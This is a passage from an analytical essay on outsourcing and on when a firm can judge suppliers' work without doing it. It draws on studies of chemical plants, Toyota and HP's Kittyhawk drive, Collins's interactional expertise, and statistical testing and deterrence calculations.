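Existing expertise can also make a firm slow. In 1981 IBM knew how to make processors and write operating systems, but its Boca Raton group still used outside suppliers, largely because IBM's usual development process would have taken much longer. Firms that make a full range of components also have a commercial reason to resist outside ones. Langlois and Robertson argued that established producers will try to avoid compatibility so that they can keep selling the complete product. An assembler with no disk drive division can switch to a better drive as soon as one is on sale.

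This view depends on the interfaces staying fixed. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki coined the term "modularity trap" for the trouble that firms organized around fixed interfaces run into when the technology changes.

### Brusoni's reply from chemical plants

In *The Limits to Specialization* (2005), the published version of the 2003 paper, Brusoni tested the view on the chemical industry, where it ought to fit well. A chemical plant consists of reactors, distillation columns and other units that specialist suppliers build to specification. Chemical engineering developed on the principle that engineers can design any process by combining a limited number of standard operations. The technology is mature, and operators, the companies that own and run the plants, have handed most of the detailed design to engineering contractors. Operators did 29 percent of their own detailed engineering in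 the early 1970s and 7 percent in the early 1990s.

Brusoni interviewed engineers at 14 companies and used data from the consulting firm Independent Project Analysis on more than 3,000 projects. Projects that operators handed entirely to contractors from the start performed worst on cost growth, rework and time to reach full operation. Projects that operators ran alone were not outstanding either, because many operators had lost experienced staff. Projects did best when operators and contractors worked as one team and whoever had the relevant expertise took the lead.

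The figures account for the size and novelty of each project, but operators chose how to run their projects, and operators that handed everything over may have been weaker to begin with. The result also doesn't show that the owner must always know the most, since contractors led some of the successful teams.

Brusoni's explanation for the pattern is more convincing than the pattern alone. He separated design work into synthesis, in which engineers decide how to divide a large problem into smaller ones, and analysis, in which they check whether the smaller problems have solutions. A firm cannot finish the synthesis and then hand all the analysis to suppliers, because engineers can compare two ways of dividing a plant only by working out, often in detail, what problems each division creates. They move back and forth between synthesis and analysis several times before they can fix the interfaces.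 A rough industry estimate is that this early stage accounts for less than 10 percent of a project's cost but determines 80 percent or more of it.

Operators therefore kept expertise in the critical steps, such as reactions, catalysts and separation. Brusoni's interviewees described operators as "problem solvers of last resort". Operators that had given up this expertise could not step in when something went wrong. Engineers also sometimes improve a plant by merging several functions into one unit, which Brusoni and Pavitt call telescoping. A firm that knew only the existing interfaces would have trouble proposing such a merger.

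Much of the interface view is still plausible despite this reply. Brusoni found that operators didn't keep expertise in every component, and that specialists could work separately once engineers had identified the important interactions and frozen them. One engineer he interviewed said that a buyer of a module needs to know only its range of operability and whether it fits. Sanchez and Mahoney therefore seem to be right about most of the parts in a plant. Their view is less convincing for the few parts that shape all the others, and for the choice of where the interfaces should go.

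The personal computer needed such work too, though the assembler didn't have to do it. A card in an early IBM-compatible computer signalled the processor on one of a few numbered lines. Two cards set to the same line could stop each other from working even if both met their specifications, and replacing one with an identical card didn't fix the problem. In the 1990s Intel, Microsoft and others introduced standards that let the computer assign the lines itself.

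Dosi and colleagues saw something similar in telecommunications, where the makers of crucial microelectronic components were taking over part of the integrator's job. A chemical company has to decide how to divide up each new plant, but computer makers can reuse one set of interfaces for millions of machines, so a few firms can do that work for the whole industry. An assembler can then manage with very little component knowledge, as long as it is willing to let its suppliers decide the design of the next computer.

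## The view that a firm may buy capacity but should not depend on others for knowledge

A computer assembler that leaves the next design to its suppliers depends on them far more than a firm that buys parts because its own factory is full. Fine and Whitney (1996), both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based their advice on outsourcing on this difference in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* They drew on visits to manufacturers, interviews and their students' internships. The paper opens with a proud remark by the head of Varian Associates, an American technology company, that the firm was "totally dependent" on its suppliers.

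A firm depends on a supplier for capacity when it buys something it could make, perhaps because it is short of money, space or managers' time, and for knowledge when it buys something it doesn't know how to make. Fine and Whitney credited the distinction to Geoffrey Parker, then a doctoral student at MIT. The two purchases look the same in the firm's accounts. The difference matters when the part fails, or when the supplier raises its price and the firm has to consider making the part itself.

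In the mid-1990s, Toyota's dependence on suppliers differed for engines, transmissions and electronics. It designed and made virtually all of its engines. It also designed all of its transmissions, but suppliers manufactured 70 percent of them, so it depended on those suppliers for capacity. For electronics, it depended on suppliers for knowledge, because it relied on them for design and development as well as manufacture. Much of this work went to Nippondenso (now Denso), a company in the Toyota group.

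Fine and Whitney thought Toyota chose these positions according to how much each part mattered, though some rested on old judgements. Electronics was becoming a larger share of a car's value and harder to separate from the rest of the design. Toyota seemed to be starting to build its own expertise in electronics, as it later did.

### A half shaft and a disk drive

In a front-wheel-drive car, a half shaft carries power from the transmission to a wheel. Its joints have to turn smoothly while the wheel steers and moves up and down. A large American car company made half shafts for its own cars and also sold them to an American competitor and a Japanese one. The American customer specified basic requirements such as torque and the mechanical connections. The Japanese customer specified these and a detailed set of tests that the design had to pass.

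A design engineer at the supplier told Fine and Whitney that the Japanese customer "wouldn't dream of telling us how to design" the joints. But if a design failed a test, the customer's engineers would steer the supplier towards a solution they already knew, because their company made similar shafts itself. The American customer could presumably have rejected a bad shaft, but Fine and Whitney thought that customer depended on the supplier to know what was wrong.

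The story comes from one engineer, and Fine and Whitney don't report whether the American customer's shafts were any worse. A supplier that learns to fix a joint for one customer can use the lesson for others, so a buyer that knows little about the part may still benefit somewhat from another buyer's knowledge. This would work only as long as the two buyers need similar parts.

Hewlett-Packard (HP), which made computers, printers and instruments, depended on others for much more. It had decided that it couldn't afford to keep up with every technology in a disk drive, and a few years later it developed the Kittyhawk, a drive smaller than a matchbox, with a group of suppliers. HP set the drive's size, storage capacity and power consumption, and used these to work out what each main part had to do. It contracted out the design of the motor, the platters that hold the data, the heads that read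 and write it, the arms that carry the heads, and the chips. The heads came from Read-Rite, a Californian company, according to StorageNewsletter's *Kittyhawk HDD From HP in 1.3-Inch Form Factor* (1992). HP's own engineers designed the operating software and the system that controls reading and writing. HP chose Citizen Watch to assemble the drives in Japan because it was good at precision work, accepted low margins and could increase output quickly.

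Fine and Whitney asked people inside and outside HP what would stop Citizen from going to the same suppliers and selling drives of its own. HP's people mostly answered that HP could predict the price and performance the market would want in two years and turn that into engineering specifications. HP felt safe because it lacked only component knowledge. Fine and Whitney were less sure, and wondered who really had the knowledge to design the drive when a different company supplied each critical component.

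HP launched the Kittyhawk in June 1992, and a marketing manager predicted that Citizen would be making 150,000 a month by the end of the year. HP abandoned the drive in 1994. StorageNewsletter's *End of 1.3-Inch HDD Kittyhawk From HP* (1994) put total shipments at no more than about 50,000. Other counts reach about 160,000, roughly one month's output at the predicted rate. Prices started at $250, and the drive held too little data for ordinary computing. HP itself put a larger drive in its OmniBook portable computer. According to Tech Monitor, the Kittyhawk had 28 percent of the open market for drives under two inches in 1993, but the mobile computers and other products it was meant for did not sell as well as HP and industry analysts had expected. Video game makers wanted a simpler and much cheaper version, but HP was unwilling to pay for another redesign.

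Citizen never replaced HP. HP's mistake was its forecast of the market, the skill its people had said would protect them. The Kittyhawk clearly shows a firm depending on another for knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the dependence did harm.

HP's later exit from disk drives doesn't supply that evidence either. Hewlett-Packard (1996) announced in July of that year that it would stop making them, at a pre-tax cost of about $150 million. The division had lost about $100 million in half a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hp Drops Disk-Drive Production*. Tech Monitor reported that HP blamed a new drive that had taken far too long to develop, and that HP's market share had been falling. In *Is The Make/Buy Decision a Core Competence?*, a lecture for MIT students, Whitney (2004) put a diagram of a disk drive next to a note that each major element came from a different source and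 that HP had left the business. Students could easily conclude that the sourcing caused the exit. HP's reliance on outside expertise may have slowed the new drive's development, but neither news report mentions it.

### Nine skills of a buyer

Fine and Whitney argued that a firm needs the same skills to buy a part well as to design a product well. Aerospace engineers start with what the customer needs, work out what each subsystem must do to meet that need, and then do the same for the parts of each subsystem. They call this requirements flowdown, and HP did it for the Kittyhawk. At every level, somebody writes a specification for somebody else to meet, and the work is much the same whether the specification goes to the next office or to another company.

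Fine and Whitney listed nine skills, each requiring more knowledge inside the firm than the one before. They only named the skills, so the right-hand column below gives an example of what each might require for a half shaft.

| What the buyer can do | What it would have to know about half shafts |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify qualified bidders | Which firms make shafts of this kind, and how reliably |
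| 2. Write a competent specification | The torque, joint angles and space available, and how the shaft affects the rest of the car |
| 3. Evaluate bids | Roughly what a shaft should cost, and whether a proposed design could work |
| 4. Verify that the item meets the specification | Which tests expose a weak joint, and how to run them |
| 5. Improve the bid | Which features add cost without adding strength, and what the alternatives are |
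| 6. Help the supplier technically | Why joints wear, overheat or crack, and which design changes cure each fault |
| 7. Help the supplier operationally | How to machine and harden the parts in volume with little scrap |
| 8. Improve the item after receipt | How to modify a finished shaft without weakening it |
| 9. Make it in-house | All of this, along with having the equipment, the materials and a trained workforce |

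Firms at the top of the table depend on their suppliers for knowledge, while those at the bottom depend on them only for capacity. Fine and Whitney held that a firm must at least be able to write a competent specification, find or develop a competent supplier, and make sure the supplier has met the specification. A firm needs these abilities even for parts it makes itself.

Even writing a specification takes engineering judgement. Fine and Whitney had a friend in the machine tool industry whose customer demanded impossible accuracy, believing this would bring the highest quality even if the supplier missed the target. They thought the customer was very rich, short of engineering skill, or both. Tighter tolerances usually cost more, and a buyer who can't tell which ones matter has to pay for all of them.

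The half-shaft case suggests that the easier skills may depend on the harder ones. The Japanese customer wrote demanding tests, which belong to the second and fourth skills, and it seems to have known what to test because it had the ninth. A buyer without that experience can copy an industry standard or hire a laboratory, but it will mostly test for failures others have already found. For Fine and Whitney, the crucial question was what else a firm must be able to do in-house to support the minimal skills, and they didn't settle it. Next to the capacity end of their list they wrote "What's the minimum that's economical to retain??" Next to the knowledge end they asked whether a firm that gets off the bus can ever get back on.

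The first four skills let a principal specify the work and check it, but correcting a mistake takes the fifth or sixth. A buyer with only the first four can reject a bad shaft but can't explain what is wrong with it. That may not matter if another supplier can deliver a good one next month, so the skills a buyer needs depend partly on what it is buying.

### When the part cannot be separated from the product

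Fine and Whitney called a part decomposable if engineers can describe it completely without describing its neighbours, and integral if they can't. Combining this distinction with the two kinds of dependency gives the four situations in the table. The judgements are Fine and Whitney's, and the examples illustrate them.

| | The firm could make the part | The firm could not make the part |
|---|---|---|
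| **Separable part** | The best opportunity: standard electric motors, bought by a machine builder that knows how to make motors | A potential trap: the components of HP's Kittyhawk |
| **Integral part** | Acceptable: Toyota's transmissions | The worst situation: the gearboxes that Company C, an aero-engine maker, bought in the 1990s |

The machine builder understands its motors and can probably buy them from several suppliers. The motors give it no advantage over its competitors, so its managers can focus on something else.

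Toyota's transmissions are harder to buy because they have to suit the engine, but Toyota's engineers designed both and settled how they work together before a supplier made anything. Even if a competitor could buy the same transmission, it would not have Toyota's understanding of how to fit it to the car.

HP's parts may fit together well, so Sanchez and Mahoney would see little reason to worry. Fine and Whitney worried about who earns the money. If the suppliers know at least as much as the buyer, and anyone can get the same components, the buyer's partners can eventually do without it.

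A buyer is in the worst position when it can't write a complete specification for a part and doesn't understand the part either. The specification is incomplete because what the part must do depends on the parts around it, so a supplier can deliver something that passes every test and still fails in the product. The buyer then has to find the cause without that understanding. Changing suppliers wouldn't easily solve the problem, since the new one would get the same incomplete specification. Fine and Whitney expected such a firm to spend so much time on rework that the project might fail. Their example was production equipment, which they thought Toyota made for itself largely to avoid this situation. Company C had much the same trouble with its gearboxes.

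It can be hard to tell whether a part is separable or integral. A half shaft looks separable to a buyer that specifies only its torque and connections. But according to Whitney, Toyota's specification for a bought drive shaft also covered vibration. The shaft is one of many parts that together determine how noisy and rough the car feels. The American buyer may have treated an integral part as a separable one. If so, it lacked the knowledge to recognize the mistake.

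Whitney's lecture also ranked parts by how easily a firm can outsource them. The six degrees run from a commodity ordered from a catalogue to a part whose many linked characteristics require decisions and trade-offs inside the firm. He told students that a buyer needs more in-house knowledge, specifically of integration, as it moves along this scale. Such knowledge is close to what Henderson and Clark meant by architectural knowledge, and it is less than a buyer would need to make the part.

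Fine (1996) introduced the term clockspeed, for how fast an industry changes, in *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design*, and developed the idea in his book *Clockspeed* (1998). He gave a car's engine a slow clockspeed, its body a medium one and its electronics a fast one in *Value Chain Strategy*, a set of MIT Sloan School of Management lecture slides that draw on the book. He also added a column to the matrix for firms that both understand a part and make all they need of it. This arrangement is best for an integral part but "overkill" for a separable one. Within each situation, he also asked how many suppliers there are and how quickly the technology is changing.

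The engine and transmission division of General Motors worked with two consulting firms, one of them Clockspeed, Inc., to turn these ideas into a procedure. Under it, a fast-changing part that matters to customers generally counts as strategic unless there are many capable suppliers, in which case the company may treat the knowledge as a commodity and outsource development as well. This relaxes the 1996 advice considerably, because it allows a firm to depend on others for knowledge when it has enough suppliers to choose from.

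### Testing the argument

Fine and Whitney called their views "somewhat speculative" and wrote that it remained to be seen how much of the paper was true. Their evidence is anecdotal, and they did not compare outcomes at similar firms that made different choices. They relied heavily on Toyota, which differed from its American rivals in many ways besides its purchasing. They also acknowledged that Toyota might be keeping work it could have given to suppliers for less.

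Toyota's electronics don't fit the theory well. The company relied heavily on one supplier for knowledge of a fast-changing technology that was becoming more integral to the car. By Fine and Whitney's criteria that was close to the worst situation, yet they also considered Toyota very good at both design and manufacturing. Perhaps the electronics of the time were still separable enough from the rest of the car, or the harm would have taken longer to appear. Toyota's close ties with Nippondenso probably helped too, since a supplier in the same group has less reason to replace its customer. The matrix leaves out such ties. In 2004 Whitney was still asking students whether the dependence on Denso was a problem.

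IBM's experience is awkward for this view in the opposite way. Fine and Whitney used it as their main warning about suppliers that capture the profits, and in his slides for MIT Sloan School of Management Fine described the Personal Computer as a hugely successful product design and a disastrous choice of suppliers for IBM. But IBM bought the processor and the operating system mostly to save time, not because it couldn't make them, so it was closer to depending on Intel and Microsoft for capacity than for knowledge. The parts were also separable, which would put IBM in the best of the four situations. IBM still gave up control, since Intel and Microsoft could sell the same parts to its competitors. Knowing how to make a part evidently doesn't protect a firm from a supplier that controls a standard everyone else needs.

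A firm can also classify a part correctly and later find that the part has changed. Processors in early personal computers were a clear example of a separable part. By 2004, Whitney told his students, they generated so much heat that Intel was investing in cooling and working closely with the companies that designed the computers. Fine and Whitney expected such shifts and concluded that the most important skill a firm can keep is judging which of the four situations it is in. But a firm that has given up its knowledge of a part is poorly placed to make that judgement, which is also a difficulty with Brusoni and Prencipe's model.

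The two categories are also coarse, and Fine and Whitney recognized this by describing a range of hybrids between them. BMW builds prototype battery cells, so it is near the bottom of the list of nine skills and depends on its suppliers mostly for capacity. Company C after 1990 is harder to place. Suppliers designed and made the hardware of its digital controls, so strictly speaking it depended on them for knowledge of that hardware, but it knew far more than the American half-shaft customer seems to have known. The list of skills describes both firms better than the two categories do.

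Fine and Whitney did not say how far down the list a firm should go, though a manager with a budget needs to know. They did warn that keeping too much in-house ties up capital, spreads managers over unrelated activities and shields internal suppliers from competition, and that a technological breakthrough elsewhere can make the expertise obsolete. They gave no figures for comparing these drawbacks with the harm done by ignorance. They admitted to a bias towards keeping technical capabilities when in doubt, and they thought it extremely risky to rely on a constantly changing set of suppliers. That bias is reasonable for a part like Company C's gearbox, but much less persuasive for a part that a firm can buy from ten suppliers and check on arrival.

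Dependence for capacity may also be unsafe because it can grow. Fine's slides include a diagram in which a supplier becomes more capable by doing outsourced work, and the firm then outsources more. Fine and Whitney saw this pattern in American consumer electronics. On their account, American firms began after the Second World War by paying Japanese firms to insert components into circuit boards. The American firms were presumably buying only capacity at that point, since they would have known how to do this work themselves. The Japanese firms went on to develop components and then whole products, and by the 1970s they had taken over first transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions and then colour ones.

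## The view that only those who do the work can judge it

Engineers at those American electronics firms presumably knew how to put components into a circuit board when their employers began paying Japanese firms to do it. If judgement comes only from practice, their knowledge began to lose its value once they stopped. On this view, a buyer can preserve its understanding of a part only if its engineers go on doing some of the work. Hiring good engineers and sending them to visit the supplier isn't enough.

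*Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, a 2004 Government Executive essay on American defence and space agencies, states this view bluntly, arguing that engineers become competent by "doing," not "watching". Agencies had cut their technical staff to save money, and contractors had begun to supply "capability, not just capacity", a contrast close to Fine and Whitney's distinction between two kinds of dependency. As a result, the agencies lost "decision competence", the ability to define a problem, choose an approach and confirm that the solution works. The essay blames weak oversight for the collapse of the Navy's contract for the A-12 aircraft and for a NASA disaster, but gives no evidence that engineers with more practice would have prevented either. It proposes a fairly modest remedy, that agencies do enough technical work to prepare the people who deal with industry.

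### Why practice might be necessary

Skilled people know things they never write down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that we can know more than we can tell. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory managed it from the published articles alone. Those that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser and could pass on details nobody had thought to publish, such as how short one of the wires had to be.

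Tacit knowledge matters for judging as well as for making. Someone who had only read about the laser would have seen nothing wrong with a design whose wire was too long.

Economists have measured how much people learn by doing. Kenneth Arrow, who brought the idea into economic theory in 1962, cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years although the owners did not invest in new equipment. But the workers were learning to produce, and the figures don't measure whether they also became better judges of other people's iron.

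Doing the work probably does help people judge it. Someone who has done it recently knows which steps tend to go wrong and how long they should take, so a supplier can't easily pass off carelessness as a technical difficulty. Practice also gives quick feedback. Engineers find out when a joint they designed breaks, but a reviewer who approved it may have changed jobs by then.

### Judging the result instead of the work

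Collins's lasers are also good evidence against this view. Anyone could tell whether one worked, because a working laser could vaporize concrete, even though nobody could build one from instructions.

A firm that can judge a product without knowing how to make it needs only an acceptance test that the product must pass before the firm pays, such as a computer assembler's check of a disk drive. Machine-checked proofs in mathematics are an extreme case, since a program can confirm that every step follows even if no reader could have found the proof.

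Firms can also pay someone else to judge the work. In Britain a shop can't describe most jewellery as gold until an assay office has tested the metal. The customer can rely on the test without knowing metallurgy, and the assayer doesn't have to be able to make a ring. But a laboratory tests what its client asks it to test, so its report probably won't mention a weakness the client doesn't know about.

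Rival suppliers have the practical experience that a buyer lacks and a strong incentive to point out weaknesses in a competitor's design, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. The buyer may end up with two experts who disagree, and must then decide which to believe.

### Interactional expertise

Someone may understand a kind of work without being able to do it. Collins became an example. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, and from the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to nearly all their conferences and workshops. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he says that he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He could still discuss the physics with physicists over lunch, and he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements.

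Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They argue that people can acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in the conversation of practitioners. They also think peer reviewers of scientific work depend on it, as do managers of technical projects, who can't practise every specialty they deal with.

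Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO project, shows some of what such a person can do. LIGO's detectors were to have arms 4 kilometres long. Collins, drawing on a disaffected LIGO scientist, claimed that the team hadn't learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the extra length would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the large detectors needed to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring noise of its own, but he considered this a matter of tedious hard work, not a fundamental problem.

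Collins found a gap that a reader of the plans could easily have missed. It's less clear how much credit he deserves, since a practitioner first raised the doubt.

Collins then tested his understanding with an imitation game, in which a person tries to pass as a member of a group. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The organizers had banned mathematical questions and edited out signs of personal style, so the result applies only to understanding that people can show in words.

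In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more kinds of people. One question was which sources of noise a detector would avoid by going underground and using very cold equipment. Markers gave each answer from 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
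| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

Collins's own marks are the most relevant here, because a buyer's job is closer to marking answers than to writing them. He couldn't do the work, yet his marks separated the specialists from everyone else more sharply than the specialists' own marks did. The two social scientists in the last column gave every group between 17 and 20. A buyer in their position would have little chance of picking the better of two consultants.

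The other physicists worked in the same department as the specialists but did little better than the social scientists who knew Collins's work. A firm therefore can't assume that any competent engineer on its staff can judge a specialist's work. The groups were tiny, though, and Collins arranged the test himself.

The test also shows how this kind of expertise goes out of date. Collins had attended only about one meeting a year in the preceding few years. On the question about going underground, he thought the specialists were wrong because he believed the main benefit was escaping changes in air density, which pull slightly on the detector's mirrors. That had been the accepted view about a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. His outdated knowledge led him to mark down correct answers, and a carmaker's engineers could misjudge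 a supplier's new design for the same reason.

Collins thought he could repair technical gaps like this one with a short conversation or a few emails. Keeping track of whom to believe was harder. After the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he counted 45 senders in the emails he had saved from the first two days, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He guessed that a few years earlier he would have known about 40.

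Some critics think Collins gives practice too small a role. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that people become experts through bodily practice, and Ribeiro and Lima later argued similarly that deep understanding must rest on it. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that a criminologist can understand crime without committing any. They accept that learners reach that understanding more efficiently if they see the work as well as hear about it. They also think a community can't maintain its understanding unless some members practise, since there would be no language of tennis without tennis players.

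A buyer's engineers can keep up by talking to people who make the part, but if all of those people work for the supplier, the buyer's knowledge also depends on the supplier's candour. Company C's partnerships with universities gave the engine maker people to talk to who weren't selling it anything.

### Surgeons and gymnastics judges

Researchers in surgery have tested whether people who can't operate can recognize someone who can. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) asked 149 volunteers to rate videos of surgeons removing a prostate on a robotic simulator. The volunteers' 1,490 ratings separated experienced surgeons from novices, who had never performed a robotic operation on a patient, on only one of three parts of the operation. Asked whether they would trust the surgeon in the video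 to operate on them, the volunteers said yes in 49 percent of the ratings of novices and 52 percent of those of experienced surgeons.

Two experienced surgeons who rated the same videos could tell novices from experienced colleagues, but couldn't reliably place the group in between. They had also been trained in rating, unlike the volunteers. In earlier studies laypeople did well at picking out good surgeons, but the surgeons were doing simple exercises such as moving pegs.

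Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, got a similar result with real operations on the oesophagus. Laypeople's scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with experts' detailed assessments, while the experts' quick ratings had one of 0.76. The experts' correlation is inflated because the same people gave both sets of ratings. The study also covered only eight operations, and the experts' quick ratings were almost unrelated to how many such operations the surgical team had done.

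These laypeople had not spent a decade among surgeons, as Collins had among physicists. The surgical studies are good evidence that watching without understanding isn't enough, but they don't show whether an informed person who has never operated could judge the work.

*Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018) had 35 judges assess videos of 21 gymnasts performing a vault. Judges who could do the vault themselves were no more accurate than those who couldn't, while judges with a higher licence were more accurate than those with a lower one. But on the balance beam, judges who could perform the skill were better at detecting the angles of the gymnast's joints, and among trampoline judges, experience as an athlete mattered more than experience of judging. So being able to do a skill, or having done it, helps people judge some skills but not others, and I know of no rule for telling in advance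 which.

### Three kinds of fault

Whether a buyer needs practice, understanding or only a test depends largely on where the faults in the work would show.

| Where the fault shows | Example | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| In a test at delivery | A disk drive that ignores a command | A valid test, and someone to run it |
| Rarely, or after long use | A gearbox whose bearings seize in service | Someone who can judge the design and how the supplier made it |
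| Only in the method | A calculation that uses a program outside its range | Someone who knows the method well |

A faulty gearbox can pass every test on the day it arrives, because its bearings have not yet run long or hard enough to fail. An error in a calculation may never become apparent, because a wrong number looks like a right one. Brusoni's imaginary engineer had an impossible answer as a warning, but most wrong answers are more plausible.

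By 1996, Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost nearly all credibility. That year he published a paper linking his results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he himself was the only person who had read it. To an outsider the paper looked like an important discovery, and in 2015 it still passed a preprint server's automatic screening. Specialists relied on what they knew about Weber instead of checking the paper for errors. This shortcut works only for people who know the field well, and it can be unfair.

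The categories overlap, and knowledge can move a fault from one to another. When contractors built the US Navy's submarine *Seawolf*, they chose a titanium alloy for the torpedo tube doors because it was as strong as steel and half the weight. Some titanium alloys crack under stress in seawater. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory had measured this many years earlier, but nobody asked them. The Navy discovered the problem by luck, when a hinge pin of the same alloy broke in a press during construction. A strength test in air would have missed the weakness, but a test in seawater could have shown it quickly, because cracks in some alloys grow fast enough to watch. The scientists knew which test to run because they had studied alloys, and they did not need to know how to build a submarine.

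### How much testing it takes

A buyer without such knowledge might test for longer. If a product fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it survives n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, the buyer needs enough trials without a failure that a product with a rate of p would survive them less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is about 3/p.

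| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

To show with 95 percent confidence that a product fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a buyer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the buyer needs about 4,600. A single failure during the test raises the 95 percent requirement to about 4,700. Even a product that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the buyer asked for, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

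Drug regulators use the same arithmetic when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 3,000 patients took the drug without that effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, assuming the doctors would have noticed the effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. A buyer should ask the same about a supplier's tests. Running 1,000 gearboxes for a month gives about 83 years of operation in total, but it can't reveal wear that starts in the second year.

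Testing becomes impractical for systems with the strictest safety requirements. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability of such software.

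### Judging the design and the process

Buyers of very safe systems therefore have to examine how the supplier designed and made the product. Suppose an engine control has two channels, either of which can run the engine, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Testing the pair directly would take 300 million hours. Testing one channel takes only 30,000, but the buyer then has to examine the design to judge whether the channels fail independently.

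The simple calculation holds only if the two channels fail independently. If one failure in a hundred affects both, the engine loses its control about once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than calculated. Two identical channels protect against a broken wire but not against a mistake in the program that both run. Butler and Finelli doubted that engineers could safely assume independence even when separate teams wrote the two programs. To judge independence, the buyer needs someone who can read the design and identify what the channels share.

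Physical products allow some other shortcuts. An engineer can load a chain to twice its working weight, and one successful pull gives as much evidence as many ordinary ones, because a chain that holds two tonnes will almost certainly hold one. The same shortcut doesn't work for software, since a program that handles a large number correctly may fail on a smaller one. Again, the buyer has to understand why a shortcut works to judge where it applies.

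Examining the process means asking how the supplier reviewed its drawings, traced each requirement to a test and handled the defects it found. The answers don't provide a trustworthy failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from factors like a program's structure, because the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". An inspector can also confirm that every form exists and still miss bad engineering. The writer in Government Executive complained that agencies had concentrated on administering contracts, and pointed out that a well-administered contract can still produce a deficient product.

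### What the threat of detection can do

A buyer who can't find every fault can still discourage a supplier from creating them on purpose. Suppose a maker of steel shafts can save $20,000 on a batch by shortening the heat treatment, but would lose $500,000 in penalties and future orders if the buyer found out. Call the saving s, the loss F and the chance of detection q. Shortening the treatment saves the supplier s and costs it qF on average, so a supplier that cares only about money is deterred when q is greater than s/F, which is 4 percent in this example.

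To reach that figure, the buyer could send slightly more than one batch in 25, chosen at random, to a laboratory that measures hardness. If the laboratory detects only half of the badly treated batches, the buyer has to send twice as many. Either way, the buyer doesn't need to know how to harden steel, and checking a sample costs much less than testing every batch.

The condition is harder to meet when F is small. A supplier with only $100,000 to lose will cut the corner unless the chance of detection is above 20 percent. Delaying the loss has a similar effect. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $500,000 lost in ten years is worth about $193,000 today, which raises the threshold from 4 to about 10 percent. The condition is hardest to meet when the buyer can't do without the supplier. Government Executive described some industries, including shipbuilding, as so indispensable that the government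 began budgeting to keep them in business. Such a supplier has little reason to fear losing the next order, and if its total loss would be less than $20,000, even certain detection won't deter it.

Deterrence does nothing about honest error, because a supplier that doesn't know about a fault isn't weighing the gain from cheating against the risk of being caught. The supplier of Company A's gearboxes had bought a stake in the engine programme, so it already stood to lose a lot if the gearbox failed, and it saved nothing by getting the design wrong. In the formula, s was zero, so any chance of detection met the condition, but there was still trouble with the gearbox. Larger penalties might have made the supplier check more, but it still wouldn't have known where to look. Larger penalties also give a supplier that discovers its own mistake a reason to keep quiet about it.

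### What a buyer can judge without doing the work

A buyer who cannot do the work can still judge it if a test at delivery reveals the faults and someone trustworthy chose the test. This is true of most parts in a personal computer. Random checks can also deter a supplier from deliberately cutting corners, as long as a laboratory can detect the shortcuts and the supplier has enough to lose.

To catch faults that show rarely or late, the buyer also needs people who can read a design, know how such things fail and keep up with the field. The examples of the Navy's alloy scientists and Company C's control engineers suggest that these people don't have to produce the part. But they probably need to do closely related work, such as research or testing, or at least talk regularly with people who make it. Collins's marking errors show how quickly understanding slips when contact becomes rare.

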